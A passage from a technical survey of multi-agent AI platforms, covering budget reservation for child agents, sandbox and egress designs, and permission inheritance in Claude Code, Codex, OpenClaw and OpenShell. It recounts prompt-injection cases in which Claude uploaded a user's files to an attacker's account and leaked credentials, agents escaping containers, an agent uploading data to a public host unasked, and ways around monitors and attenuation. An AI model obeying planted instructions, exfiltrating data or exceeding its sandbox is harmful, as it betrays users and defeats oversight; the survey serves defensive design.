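Suppose the child working on the orders file has $1.00 left and wants to make a call with 30,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, the call can cost up to 9 + 12 = 21 cents. Agent libOS reserves calls and tokens rather than money, but the steps are the same:

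1. The runtime works out exactly what the agent is requesting, from which provider, and the most it could use. Here that is 21 cents.
2. In one database transaction, it checks the agent's permissions again, reserves the 21 cents and records that the call is about to happen. The child has 79 cents left.
3. Immediately before sending the request, it checks that the permissions and the destination haven't changed.
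4. When the call ends, the runtime classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and records it.
5. It settles the account by replacing the reservation with the actual usage. If the model produced only 2,000 output tokens, the call cost 12 cents, so 9 cents go back and the child has 88 cents.

The difficult case is a crash or a lost connection after the request has gone out. The provider may have done the work and billed for it, or it may never have received the request. Zhang's rules give three possible settlements:

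| What the runtime can establish | Charge | Child's balance |
|---|---|---|
| The call finished and reported its usage | 12 cents | 88 cents |
| The call never started | Nothing | $1.00 |
| The call may have started, and there is no usage figure | 21 cents | 79 cents |

The runtime never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that a call didn't happen. It also doesn't automatically resend an uncertain request, since that could repeat the request's effects. If the provider keeps a receipt and the operator has installed a way to look it up, the runtime can use the receipt to resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, charging the maximum may stop an agent that still has money, but it avoids treating a paid call as free.

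These counters don't match the provider's bill exactly. Agent libOS treats a model call and its network retries as one logical call with one reservation. If the provider bills for two of the attempts, the account can show less than the operator owes.

The same uncertainty arises when a parent waits for a child. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that times out, declares the child dead and refunds its share to the parent. The child was only slow, so it finishes its work and spends the money, which the parent may also have spent. The ledger can balance throughout, with every dollar listed as available, in transit, reserved, quarantined, committed or forfeited. The paper calls this ledger conservation and distinguishes it from effect conservation, which concerns what the agents do. To avoid the double spend, a platform should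 cut off the child's access to paid services before refunding anything, or keep the share frozen until it has confirmed that the child has stopped.

The same paper considers jobs in which two agents hand work to the same third agent, so the links no longer form a tree. The third agent can't add up the budgets of all the agents above it, because if both of its parents drew on the same $10, the sum would count it twice. The platform therefore has to track which share each dollar came from.

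Reservations also tie up money. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. If it reserves five times the cost, a $10 budget allows only 20 simultaneous 10-cent calls, although it could pay for 100. Counting tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but it delayed each call by one to two seconds in Khan's measurements.

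### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Sibling agents can overspend when two parts of a program hold the same balance and each spends it without accounting for the other. Some libraries prevent this by letting a budget's owner transfer it or split it into smaller budgets, but not copy it.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library, divides budgets among agents while the program runs. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's budget. It also prevents a child from getting unlimited use of anything that is limited for the parent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 that gave a child −$5 would have ended up with $15. Version 0.0.4 fixed this, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

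Khan moves the protection to an earlier stage, when the compiler turns source code into a program. The library is written in Rust, a language in which a value can have a single owner. It offers three main operations on a budget:

- *spend* takes a budget and returns what remains, with a receipt for any later refund.
- *split* takes a budget and returns two smaller ones with the same total.
- *merge* takes two budgets and returns one.

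Each operation uses up the budget it receives. If a programmer splits a parent's budget and then tries to spend the original, or gives the same budget to two children, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. A child may still discard an unused budget, which wastes the allowance but can't break the cap.

Ownership doesn't limit the dollars. Ordinary subtraction does that when the program reserves money for each call, and Khan states the conditions under which the limit holds:

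- The estimate of input tokens is never too low.
- The provider never bills for more output tokens than the maximum the caller set.
- The charge reported for a call is at least what the provider bills.
- Prices don't change during the session.
- The amounts are small enough for the computer's integer arithmetic.

Each call *i* then costs no more than its reservation, *c*ᵢ ≤ *r*ᵢ. The library refuses any reservation that would exceed the starting budget *B*, so

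Σ *c*ᵢ ≤ Σ *r*ᵢ ≤ *B*

A shared Python counter with a correctly placed lock achieves the same result, as Khan acknowledges, but in the Rust version a programmer can't forget the lock. This guarantee applies to the source code, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always preserves it. It also covers only a single process and relies on restricting which parts of the program can create a new budget. Most agent frameworks use Python, whose compiler has no such check.

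### Costs that arrive late or stay hidden

Ye and Tan point out that the platform learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends. If it merely checks that some money is left before each call, an agent with one cent can start a call that costs 21. Parallel agents make this worse. Suppose *k* agents can have calls in progress at once and the most expensive call costs *m*. Total spending can then approach

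*B* + *k* × *m*

Thirteen agents making 21-cent calls could overshoot by almost $2.73. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget. They still report no conservation violations because they test whether the budgets handed out fit within the total, and these did. Khan found that their software can also refuse calls in advance if the programmer invokes its preflight function every time.

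The proof by Talluri and colleagues has the same weak point. It assumes that each agent stops within its own budget, but their tracker checks only whether the agent has already reached the limit. An agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens can start another step, and if that step uses 6,000 tokens, the total reaches 105,000.

The proof also assumes that the cost of each tool call is fixed. When costs vary at random, Talluri and colleagues can guarantee only that spending stays within the budget on average. For *n* steps of at most *M* tokens each, they limit the chance of exceeding the budget by *t* tokens or more to

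exp(−2*t*² / (*n* × *M*²))

With their figures of 50 steps and 6,000 tokens, the chance of an overrun of 100,000 tokens is below 0.002%. For an overrun of 30,000 tokens, the formula gives only an upper bound of 37%. An operator who needs a firm limit for every run has to reserve the maximum for each call.

The maximum cost of a call is hard to set for models that reason before they answer. According to Khan, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the caller's output limit doesn't cover, and these can amount to 5–50 times the visible text. A call reserved for 2,000 output tokens could then use 100,000 reasoning tokens. To account for these, the platform can set a separate reasoning limit with the provider and add it to each reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents. If the provider's output limit already includes reasoning, the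 reservation doesn't need this addition, so operators need to check what the limit covers.

Capping the next reply at the remaining tokens, as Concordat does, can also fail to keep an agent within its budget. If the budget counts input as well as output, an agent with 5,000 tokens left can still send a 30,000-token prompt.

Usage reports can be wrong too. When an agent cancels a reply partway through, it may never receive the final usage figure, and the partial count is too low. Zhang's rule for unknown outcomes suits this case because it charges the full reservation. Only a comparison with the actual bill will reveal a plausible but incorrect figure from a provider.

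### Which models stop siblings from spending the same money

Muruaga's model of nested permissions includes a ceiling on computing cost that cannot rise from parent to child. Like the limit on blast radius, the ceiling applies to each child separately, so three children of an agent with a $6 ceiling can each spend $6, for a total of $18. Making the checks one at a time doesn't prevent this if each check reads a different child's counter.

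Other designs rule this out, each under its own assumptions:

| Source | What prevents it | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Talluri and colleagues | The children's budgets and the parent's own costs must fit within the parent's budget | The check covers every spawn, and every agent stops at its limit |
| Ye and Tan | The children's limits must add up to no more than the parent's | An outside monitor halts agents in time |
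| Zhang | Every charge also counts against all ancestors | Every operation passes through the runtime and reserves its maximum first |
| *AESP* | A child's limits come out of what its parent has left | One service approves all policies and records all spending |
| *L3M* | The harness refuses loans larger than the parent's remainder | The loans belong to a single batch |
| Sikaroudi | A handoff removes the child's share from the parent | Agents hand over work only through the library |
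| Khan | The compiler rejects a copied budget | All agents run in one process |

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* also removes each share from the parent in one indivisible step, and it focuses the most on agents running on several machines. For that setting, Khan sketches but has not built a service that would hold the official balance for each session and lend small amounts to individual processes. The hard part is deciding what to do with a loan when the connection fails before the process has reported what it spent.

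## How deployed platforms isolate the code that agents run

Permission and budget models all rely on a checkpoint that every action must pass through, but a program that an agent starts can bypass the harness. A sandbox closes the routes around the harness or directs them through a point that the platform controls.

Most public knowledge about deployed sandboxes comes from the companies that build them. These companies choose which failures to disclose, so their accounts can show that a design shipped or a particular failure happened, but not how often sandboxes fail. The most candid account is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, which describes several of the company's own mistakes. NVIDIA has documented OpenShell, its open-source runtime for agents, at length, but the company also sells the hardware it recommends for running OpenShell.

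### One file read and one network request

Suppose the child agent working on the orders file runs the shop's tests, and a third-party package in them tries to open a file of cloud passwords in the developer's home directory and then connect to an unfamiliar server. Without a sandbox, both attempts succeed. The package makes these requests through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows them because the package runs under the developer's account.

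Operating-system rules can restrict what one process, and everything it starts, may ask the kernel to do. Apple's Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a reduced view of the filesystem, which can leave out the password file entirely. Landlock checks each path against a list, and seccomp filters system calls by type. Seccomp can block all new connections, but it can't distinguish one file from another because it receives a memory address instead of the file's name. Platforms therefore combine it with bubblewrap or Landlock.

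What the package can do depends on how strict the sandbox's rules are. Claude Code's sandbox, which uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, allows reads and denies network access by default, according to Anthropic. Under those defaults, the package could read the passwords but not send them anywhere itself. If it printed them, though, they would enter the agent's context with the rest of the test output.

A container gives a group of processes its own filesystem, process list and network connection, but the processes still run on the host's kernel. A package running in the container can't find the password file in the developer's home directory unless somebody has mounted that directory there. Its connections leave through a virtual link, and the platform decides where that link leads. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell's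 link leads only to a proxy, so a program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its proxy settings. The weak point is the kernel, where a flaw can expose the host and every other container on it.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that carries out Linux system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the host. When the package tries to open the password file, gVisor searches the files that belong to the sandbox. It also handles network connections in its own code. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then the host. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run one of their containers as root, the all-powerful administrator account, because root inside gVisor has no such power over the host.

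A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from the host. The guest kernel reads files from a virtual disk and sends network traffic through a virtual network card, which the host can connect to a proxy or leave disconnected. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has to break the hypervisor or the code that emulates the disk and network card. MicroVMs such as Amazon's Firecracker emulate only a few devices, which shortens start-up and leaves less code to attack.

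| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules permit | Almost none | Almost none |
| Container | The kernel, and mounted folders | Setting up the container | Little, since there is no second kernel |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind gVisor's own, and mounted folders | Setting up the container and starting gVisor | One gVisor kernel per sandbox |
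| Full virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and mounted folders | Booting an operating system | A whole guest system |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware and hypervisor, with fewer virtual devices and no mounted folders | Under 125 milliseconds | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's own memory |

Exact figures for isolation overhead are scarce. Anthropic gives none for its three designs, describing them only as a low-latency native sandbox, a container start and a full virtual machine boot. The Firecracker figures come from a 2020 paper by its developers. At 5 MB per agent, the tree of 3,906 agents described earlier would need about 20 GB of memory for the isolation layer before any guest had loaded a program.

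In October, NVIDIA (2026) published newer figures in a machine-written summary of a post on OpenShell. The cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera processor as on a leading x86 chip, and one rack supported over 11,000 agent environments at once. The speed figure compares two processors, so it doesn't help an operator choose between a container and a virtual machine.

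### Three products, three designs

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of its three main agent products, depending on where the code runs and who is watching it.

On claude.ai, code runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so the containers mainly protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. The drawback is that the agent can't work on the user's own files or keep its files after the session ends.

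Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where it needs access to files, a shell and a network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running a shell command or going online. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, a figure Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa also cite, and that users paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

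The first remedy was an operating-system sandbox that lets Claude Code work largely without asking for permission. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

A later addition, auto mode, has a model-based classifier approve commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does something risky that nobody asked for. Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox. Across a tree, such misses add up. If four agents each attempt one overeager action and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

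1 − 0.83⁴ = 53%

Human supervision also can't easily compensate for gaps in isolation. Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course. Anthropic expects this style of supervision to be much less effective once several agents are running.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic runs it in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. The user picks a folder, and the virtual machine mounts only that folder and Claude's own settings folder from the host. The mount can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms are outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of the guest.

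The first version of Cowork ran both the agent loop and code execution inside a virtual machine. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. Planted text or a tired user can cause that process to exempt a command, and Cowork had no such process. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so the agent can now help diagnose a failed start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the file and network controls still apply to the code.

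Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them had to communicate with databases there. These servers run outside the virtual machine, like any other software the user installs. If a child agent in Cowork calls a local database tool, any harm could extend to whatever that tool can reach.

### Which parts failed

Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor all proved dependable, and that the flaws were in the code its own engineers had built around them.

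One group of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so settings written by a stranger could trigger commands. The fix was to read project settings only after the user accepts. Platforms must also find the real destination of a file path before checking whether access is allowed, because a link in a permitted folder can point somewhere else.

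In another case, an agent leaked credentials even though every component worked as designed. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

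The conclusion about standard components covers one company's products up to May 2026, and other evidence is less reassuring. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) cite cases of agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs. They also cite known vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. NVIDIA (2026) justifies its safety platform by citing several leading laboratories whose agents broke out of test environments. The two views are partly compatible. A mature hypervisor has survived years of attacks that a new proxy hasn't faced, so a review should start with the proxy. But that record offers little protection if an operator configures the hypervisor badly or an agent finds an unknown bug.

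### What an allowed address allows

The failure that Anthropic calls its most consequential was in egress control. Cowork's proxy had a list of permitted addresses, which included Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list.

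Anthropic now treats each entry on the list of allowed addresses as permission to use everything that address offers, though it previously thought of the list as a set of places that were safe to contact. Allowing an agent to contact a mail provider to read messages also lets it send them, and allowing it to fetch code from a hosting site also lets it publish code there.

Anthropic fixed the fault by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests with anyone else's key are rejected. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer.

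OpenShell's proxy has several levels of scrutiny. According to the June 2026 documentation, an address with no further settings gets the lightest, in which the proxy checks the destination, the port and the program making the connection, then passes the data along unread. An operator can add rules for individual requests, so that an agent may read from a service but not write to it. To apply these rules, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again.

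Even these rules only log violations by default, so a request that breaks one still goes through until the operator switches the address from "audit" to "enforce". NVIDIA sensibly recommends starting in audit mode to test the rules, but if the operator then forgets to switch, deletions that break the rules will be logged but not blocked.

A rule limiting which operations are allowed would have stopped the Cowork leak only by blocking all uploads. If the product needs uploads, the proxy must also check whose account receives them, as Anthropic's fix does.

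Without egress control, an agent may send data out to be helpful. Perot and Chen asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for a screenshot of a web page. Its chat interface couldn't display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image host and replied with the link. The gVisor sandbox worked correctly throughout. No harm resulted because the page was gVisor's own website, but the same workaround would have leaked data if the page had contained customer records.

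### OpenShell and the place for credentials

OpenShell's sandbox can be a Docker container, a Podman container or a microVM, according to NVIDIA. OpenShell adds a set of programs that decide what may cross the sandbox's boundary. Abdollahi and colleagues describe how these programs fit together. A user sets up agents, policies and credentials through the gateway, which in OpenShell is a control centre with a broader role than the checkpoint for calls described earlier. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor, which makes the decisions while the agent runs. Inside the sandbox, a small unprivileged process called the broker starts the agent and intercepts its attempts to use the network.

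For the misbehaving test package, the file read ends quickly. The broker has set Landlock rules for the sandbox, the password file isn't on the list, and the kernel refuses. A network request takes longer:

1. The package tries to open a connection. The broker catches the system call with seccomp and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the destination with the policy. Where the operator has set rules for individual requests, it checks those as well.
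3. If the service needs a login, the program has only a placeholder to offer. The supervisor replaces it with the real key after the checks have passed.
4. The supervisor opens the real connection and relays the data in both directions.

If a program gets past the broker, it meets an outer barrier that blocks every network path except the channel to the supervisor.

In the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted process. The supervisor applies the policy and handles the keys, so an agent that took over a sandbox could have attacked both from within. By October, NVIDIA described the supervisor as completely separate from the sandbox. *Airlock* goes further and puts the supervisor and agent in separate virtual machines that the hardware protects from each other.

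Keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects against theft because the agent has no key to leak, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Cowork also keeps the user's credentials outside, in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a token with fewer rights, valid for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. But an agent under an attacker's influence can still use the key through the supervisor for any request that the policy permits. The attacker loses access when the sandbox shuts down, but by then the agent may have deleted the customer's orders.

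OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but the operator can update network rules at any time while the agent works. If an agent requests an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the request and prompts the operator to approve or deny it. An approved address stays open as long as the sandbox exists, so a few hurried approvals can leave a long-running agent with more access than anyone planned.

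A component called the policy prover can catch some of this. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes how the prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within the organisation's limits and, if it doesn't, produces a specific action that would exceed them. The prover checks the written policy and, like the models of attenuation, depends on a list that somebody has drawn up. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged the cost and management effort of running OpenShell to be considerable.

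### Whether child agents get their own sandbox

When an agent spawns a child, the simplest choice is to run the child in the same sandbox. In the OpenShell deployment that Abdollahi and colleagues describe, one container holds the agent, its tools and its subagents. The operating-system controls carry over to any process the agent launches, so a child can't escape them by starting another program. Sharing the sandbox lets the child start quickly, without a second copy of the files, and leave its work where the parent can find it.

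The drawback of a shared sandbox is that one policy has to cover every agent in it. Suppose one child in the web shop job reads confidential supplier contracts and another browses suppliers' websites. The sandbox must permit both. The harness can withhold the contract-reading tool from the browsing child, but a program that this child runs can still open the contract files directly and reach every address on the list. The tool lists therefore satisfy attenuation, but the code that the children run has the same access throughout the tree. Similarly, if an operator approves an address for one child, its siblings may be able to use it too. OpenShell's check on which program is connecting won't separate them if they use the same program.

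With separate sandboxes, the contract reader can have the files without network access, and the browser can have network access without the contracts. Their policies can then follow *C* ⊆ *P* for files and addresses as well as tools. An operator could in principle check this with OpenShell's policy prover, using the parent's policy as the limit on the child's. Each separate sandbox adds a start-up delay, uses some memory, and requires copying files in and results out. This is probably tolerable for a tree of 13 agents, but for a tree of hundreds, a platform might put children with identical needs together and reserve separate sandboxes for those that handle secrets or read untrusted material.

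An agent that creates its child's sandbox by directly controlling the host's container system could give the new container access to the host itself. The agent can instead send a request to a service outside its own sandbox, such as OpenShell's gateway, that applies the policy.

Perot and Chen ran three different agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and gave one of them, Hermes Agent, an additional sandbox for the code it writes. That sandbox had its own copy of Docker, so Hermes could start containers freely, and all of them stayed within the outer gVisor boundary, isolated from the host and the agent's own files. However, the containers share a single gVisor kernel, so they are less strongly isolated from one another than from the host. The three agents were peers rather than a parent and its children. Perot and Chen showed that the arrangement runs but did not test it against an attacker.

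Those agents communicated through a chat server. Any tree of agents needs a similar channel, and separate sandboxes don't stop planted instructions from spreading through it. Anthropic sees a benefit in having a child agent read untrusted pages and return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns against trusting the result more than other tool output just because it came from "us".

### Separate working copies

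Coding platforms often give each child agent its own working copy of the repository. Git, the usual version-control software, can create these copies, called worktrees, in separate directories. The children then can't accidentally overwrite each other's work, and the parent merges their changes at the end.

Giving each child agent its own worktree separates only writes, and only as long as each child stays in its own directory. The processes still run under the same account on the same machine, so each can read the other copies, the developer's home directory and any credentials there. They also have the same network access, and the worktrees share the repository's history and normally its settings. If two children's tests use the same database, one child can delete records that the other is testing. Worktrees prevent editing conflicts, but a platform that needs protection from hostile code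 has to put a sandbox around each one.

### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies run endpoint detection software on their computers, which monitors files and processes for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The software could detect that a virtual machine was running, but the boundary that contained Claude also hid every program and file inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. gVisor causes a milder form of the problem because it handles most system calls itself, so tools that monitor the host's kernel never receive them. When only operating-system rules confine the agent, its processes remain visible.

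A monitor inside the sandbox could observe everything, but an agent that takes control there could switch it off. NVIDIA runs a second monitor, Sentry, outside the sandbox on a separate network processor with its own chip. In its largest systems, NVIDIA places that processor on the only path between the agent and the model, so an agent that takes over the host's operating system would still have to get past Sentry.

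A monitor at the sandbox's exit can record only the traffic that leaves. If the test package reads a contract and changes a local file, the monitor has nothing to record. If the agent then includes the contract in its next model call, the monitor can record the text, but in a shared sandbox the traffic from every sibling agent takes the same route. The monitor can therefore identify the sandbox but not the child agent, unless the harness labels each call with the agent that made it.

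## What current platforms let a child agent inherit, spend and return

Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenAI's cloud service all let agents start child agents, but their limits differ widely. By default, one request can have at most three child agents working at once on one platform and several thousand on another. The figures here come from the vendors' documentation, which describes only how the software is meant to behave.

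### Depth and number of children

Claude Code's depth limit has changed at least twice since the spring. Child agents originally couldn't start other agents. According to a guide by Kno2gether, version 2.1.172 allowed five levels by default from 9 June 2026, though the official documentation still ruled out nesting at the time. By late November, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* listed the default as three levels. At the lowest level, the harness withholds the tool for starting agents, so the child has to do the work itself. A session can also run only 20 child agents at once. Beyond that, a spawn fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry.

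In June, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default depth of 1 for Codex, so the root agent could start children but the children couldn't start their own. Up to six child threads could be open at once. OpenAI warned that a greater depth could turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated fan-out. The September edition no longer lists a depth setting. The thread limit remains under a new name, and Codex picks a value if the user doesn't. A team that relied on a depth of 1 should test whether its current version still stops a child from spawning agents.

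By default, OpenClaw allows five levels of agents and five active children per agent (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*). Agents at the lowest level get no tools for starting other agents.

OpenAI's Responses API, a cloud service that lets developers' programs call its models, has a multi-agent mode in beta. The mode allows three active child agents across the whole tree by default, with no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of child agents.

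| Platform | Documentation | Levels below the root | Child agents at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads per session |
| Codex | September 2026 | No setting listed | Chosen by Codex or the user |
| OpenClaw | October 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent |
| Responses API | November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 per tree |

OpenClaw limits the number of children per agent, so the total can multiply at every level. Its defaults permit the full tree calculated earlier for fan-out 5 and depth 5, which has 3,906 active agents, 3,125 of them at the lowest level. If each agent took only five steps, the input tokens alone would cost about $350 at $3 per million, before any caching discount. OpenClaw's example configuration reduces the depth to 2, which permits 5 + 25 = 30 descendants. The highest permitted settings, 20 children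 per agent and five levels, allow 3,368,420 descendants. Only eight of an agent's children would run at the same time unless the operator also raised a second limit, and the capacity of the computer or the model provider's limits would stop the tree long before it reached that size.

### Why a limit on parallel work doesn't cap the total

A limit on how many agents run at once controls how fast a tree spends money but not how much it spends in total, because a new child can replace each one that finishes. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no limit on the total number of child agents in a session.

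If each working child agent makes a 12-cent call every 30 seconds, it spends $14.40 an hour. At that rate, three children would spend $43.20 an hour, 20 would spend $288, and the 3,125 agents at the bottom of OpenClaw's largest tree would spend $45,000.

A low depth limit doesn't solve this either. In June, Codex had an experimental tool that started one child for every row of a spreadsheet. A file with 10,000 rows would produce 10,000 children, six at a time, all at depth 1.

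The concurrency limits have exceptions too. In Claude Code, resuming a finished child takes up a slot but skips the limit check, so more than 20 children can run at once. The limit doesn't apply in sessions that use an effort setting called ultracode.

Software can also be stricter than its documentation. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user reports that a session would start no more than two child agents instead of the usual six. Waiting about 12 hours didn't help, but restarting the editor and opening a new session did. The original session had run for some 1,400 turns. Finished threads may still have counted as open, though the report doesn't establish the cause. An error that let a session start too many agents would cost the user money and might go unnoticed until the bill arrived.

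### What a child gets by default

By default, a child agent in Claude Code inherits all but a few of the main conversation's tools, losing, for example, the one for asking the user questions. A background child loses some more, but keeps the shell, the file editor, web access and every MCP tool.

A developer can restrict a child's tools with an allowlist, a denylist or both, much as in Metis. Tool names can mislead, however. Anthropic's example code reviewer has no editing tools but can still change files through the shell. Giving a child persistent memory also switches on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so it can maintain its notes.

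Codex passes the parent's sandbox policy to the child. It also reapplies any choice the user made during the session, even if the child's definition is stricter. If a user starts Codex with the option that switches off its protections, a child defined as read-only loses that restriction. Claude Code has a similar rule for its permission modes, which determine when the agent must ask before acting. If the main conversation runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, the child runs in the same mode, and Claude Code ignores any stricter mode in the child's definition. In both cases the child gets no more than the parent, so attenuation still holds, but the narrower scope in the child's definition has no effect.

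OpenClaw lets operators set tool permissions based on who messages the agent. A child copies the sender's permissions when it starts and normally keeps them even if the operator later changes the sender's. New restrictions on the whole installation, the sandbox or the model provider do apply to running children, as do changes to the depth limit. To revoke a running child's access, an operator therefore has to use one of those restrictions or stop the child.

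In the Responses API, every agent in the tree shares the same model and tools, so the platform offers no way to narrow a child's scope. The application can do this itself for tools that it runs, because each request includes the path of the agent that made it, such as /root/reviewer/tester. For example, the application could refuse to send an email for that agent but allow the root to send one. It can't check requests this way for tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, such as web search.

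### How a child can get more than its parent

The formal models forbid a child's scope from exceeding its parent's, but the documentation of three of these platforms describes ways around that rule:

- **Extra services in Claude Code.** A child's definition can connect it to MCP servers that the main conversation doesn't have. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main context.
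- **Broader tools for a grandchild.** By Claude Code's documented rules, a child limited to reading files can start a general-purpose agent that can edit them, provided it has the tool for starting agents. Anthropic recommends withholding that tool from a reviewer that should stay read-only.
- **A different sandbox in Codex.** A child's definition can set its own sandbox mode and MCP servers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a child for debugging web pages can write to the workspace and control a browser.
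- **Other credentials in OpenClaw.** A child can run as a different configured agent, if the operator allows it, and then uses that agent's logins. It can also fall back on a set of shared logins, and no setting prevents this.

A person usually wrote the definition that grants the child extra access, but the parent chooses when to start the child and what task to give it. A parent under an attacker's influence can therefore ask the child to do things the parent can't do itself. An operator estimating how much damage an agent could do has to include the access of every kind of agent it can start, directly or through other agents.

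Claude Code limits who can write such a definition. It ignores MCP servers and permission modes in definitions that come with a plugin, and it connects to servers defined in a project's files only after the user has trusted the project folder. Before version 2.1.238, it connected to them without checking this. An organisation's administrators can set restrictions that apply to every child.

A permission granted to a child can also extend to its parent. When a background child in Claude Code needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to the main conversation as well as the child.

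### What happens when the parent stops

If a parent stops and its children continue, they may spend money on results that no agent will read. OpenClaw has the clearest rule for this. Cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants, and the stop command in the main chat stops every agent below it. Resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished children. If any don't stop, OpenClaw reports the failure before it clears anything, so the user can find the remaining tasks and try again.

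OpenClaw also automatically withdraws a child's access to private memory when someone resets or removes any agent in the chain from the child to the root. The platform checks every link in that chain before the child can use the memory, so the child's next attempt fails. This check doesn't cover the child's other permissions.

According to Claude Code's documentation, a parent agent in an interactive terminal waits for its background children before it finishes. In programs built with the SDK, a parent can finish first, and any child still running then reports to the main conversation. *Create custom subagents* explains how to stop one child but doesn't cover what happens to that child's descendants. An operator can test this by starting a grandchild on a long task, stopping its parent and checking whether the work continues. Shell commands need the same test, because a command that a background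 child started can keep running after the child's turn ends.

Claude can send a message to resume a child agent that it stopped earlier. If the user stopped the child, however, Claude Code refuses the message until the user has resumed the child.

Codex users can ask the main agent to stop a particular child, and the editor extension can stop all of them at once. ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's servers, shows the children's activity in its web sidebar, but users can't stop a child from there. In the Responses API, one agent can interrupt another's turn without deleting the other's context. An application can also keep an agent waiting by withholding the result of a tool that the application runs, but this doesn't work on agents that use only OpenAI's own tools.

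### What each platform counts as spending

All child agents in Claude Code share the main conversation's usage limits. These limits cover the whole tree of agents, but the user's other work counts toward them too, so they don't set a separate budget for the tree. A developer can also set a maximum number of turns for each kind of child, though at the rate assumed earlier, 30 turns could still use 930,000 input tokens. Claude can resume a child that has reached its maximum, so this setting doesn't strictly limit the child's total turns.

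Codex has a feature closer to the tree budgets in the formal models. The developer rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, describes a token budget that all agent threads in one run share. The project accepted the change in June. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, lists the setting as under development and off by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, points out that Codex's older token budget applies to a single model call. It can't limit a run in which several agents each make many calls.

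The shared budget counts weighted tokens:

used = *w*ₛ × sampled tokens + *w*ₚ × prefill tokens

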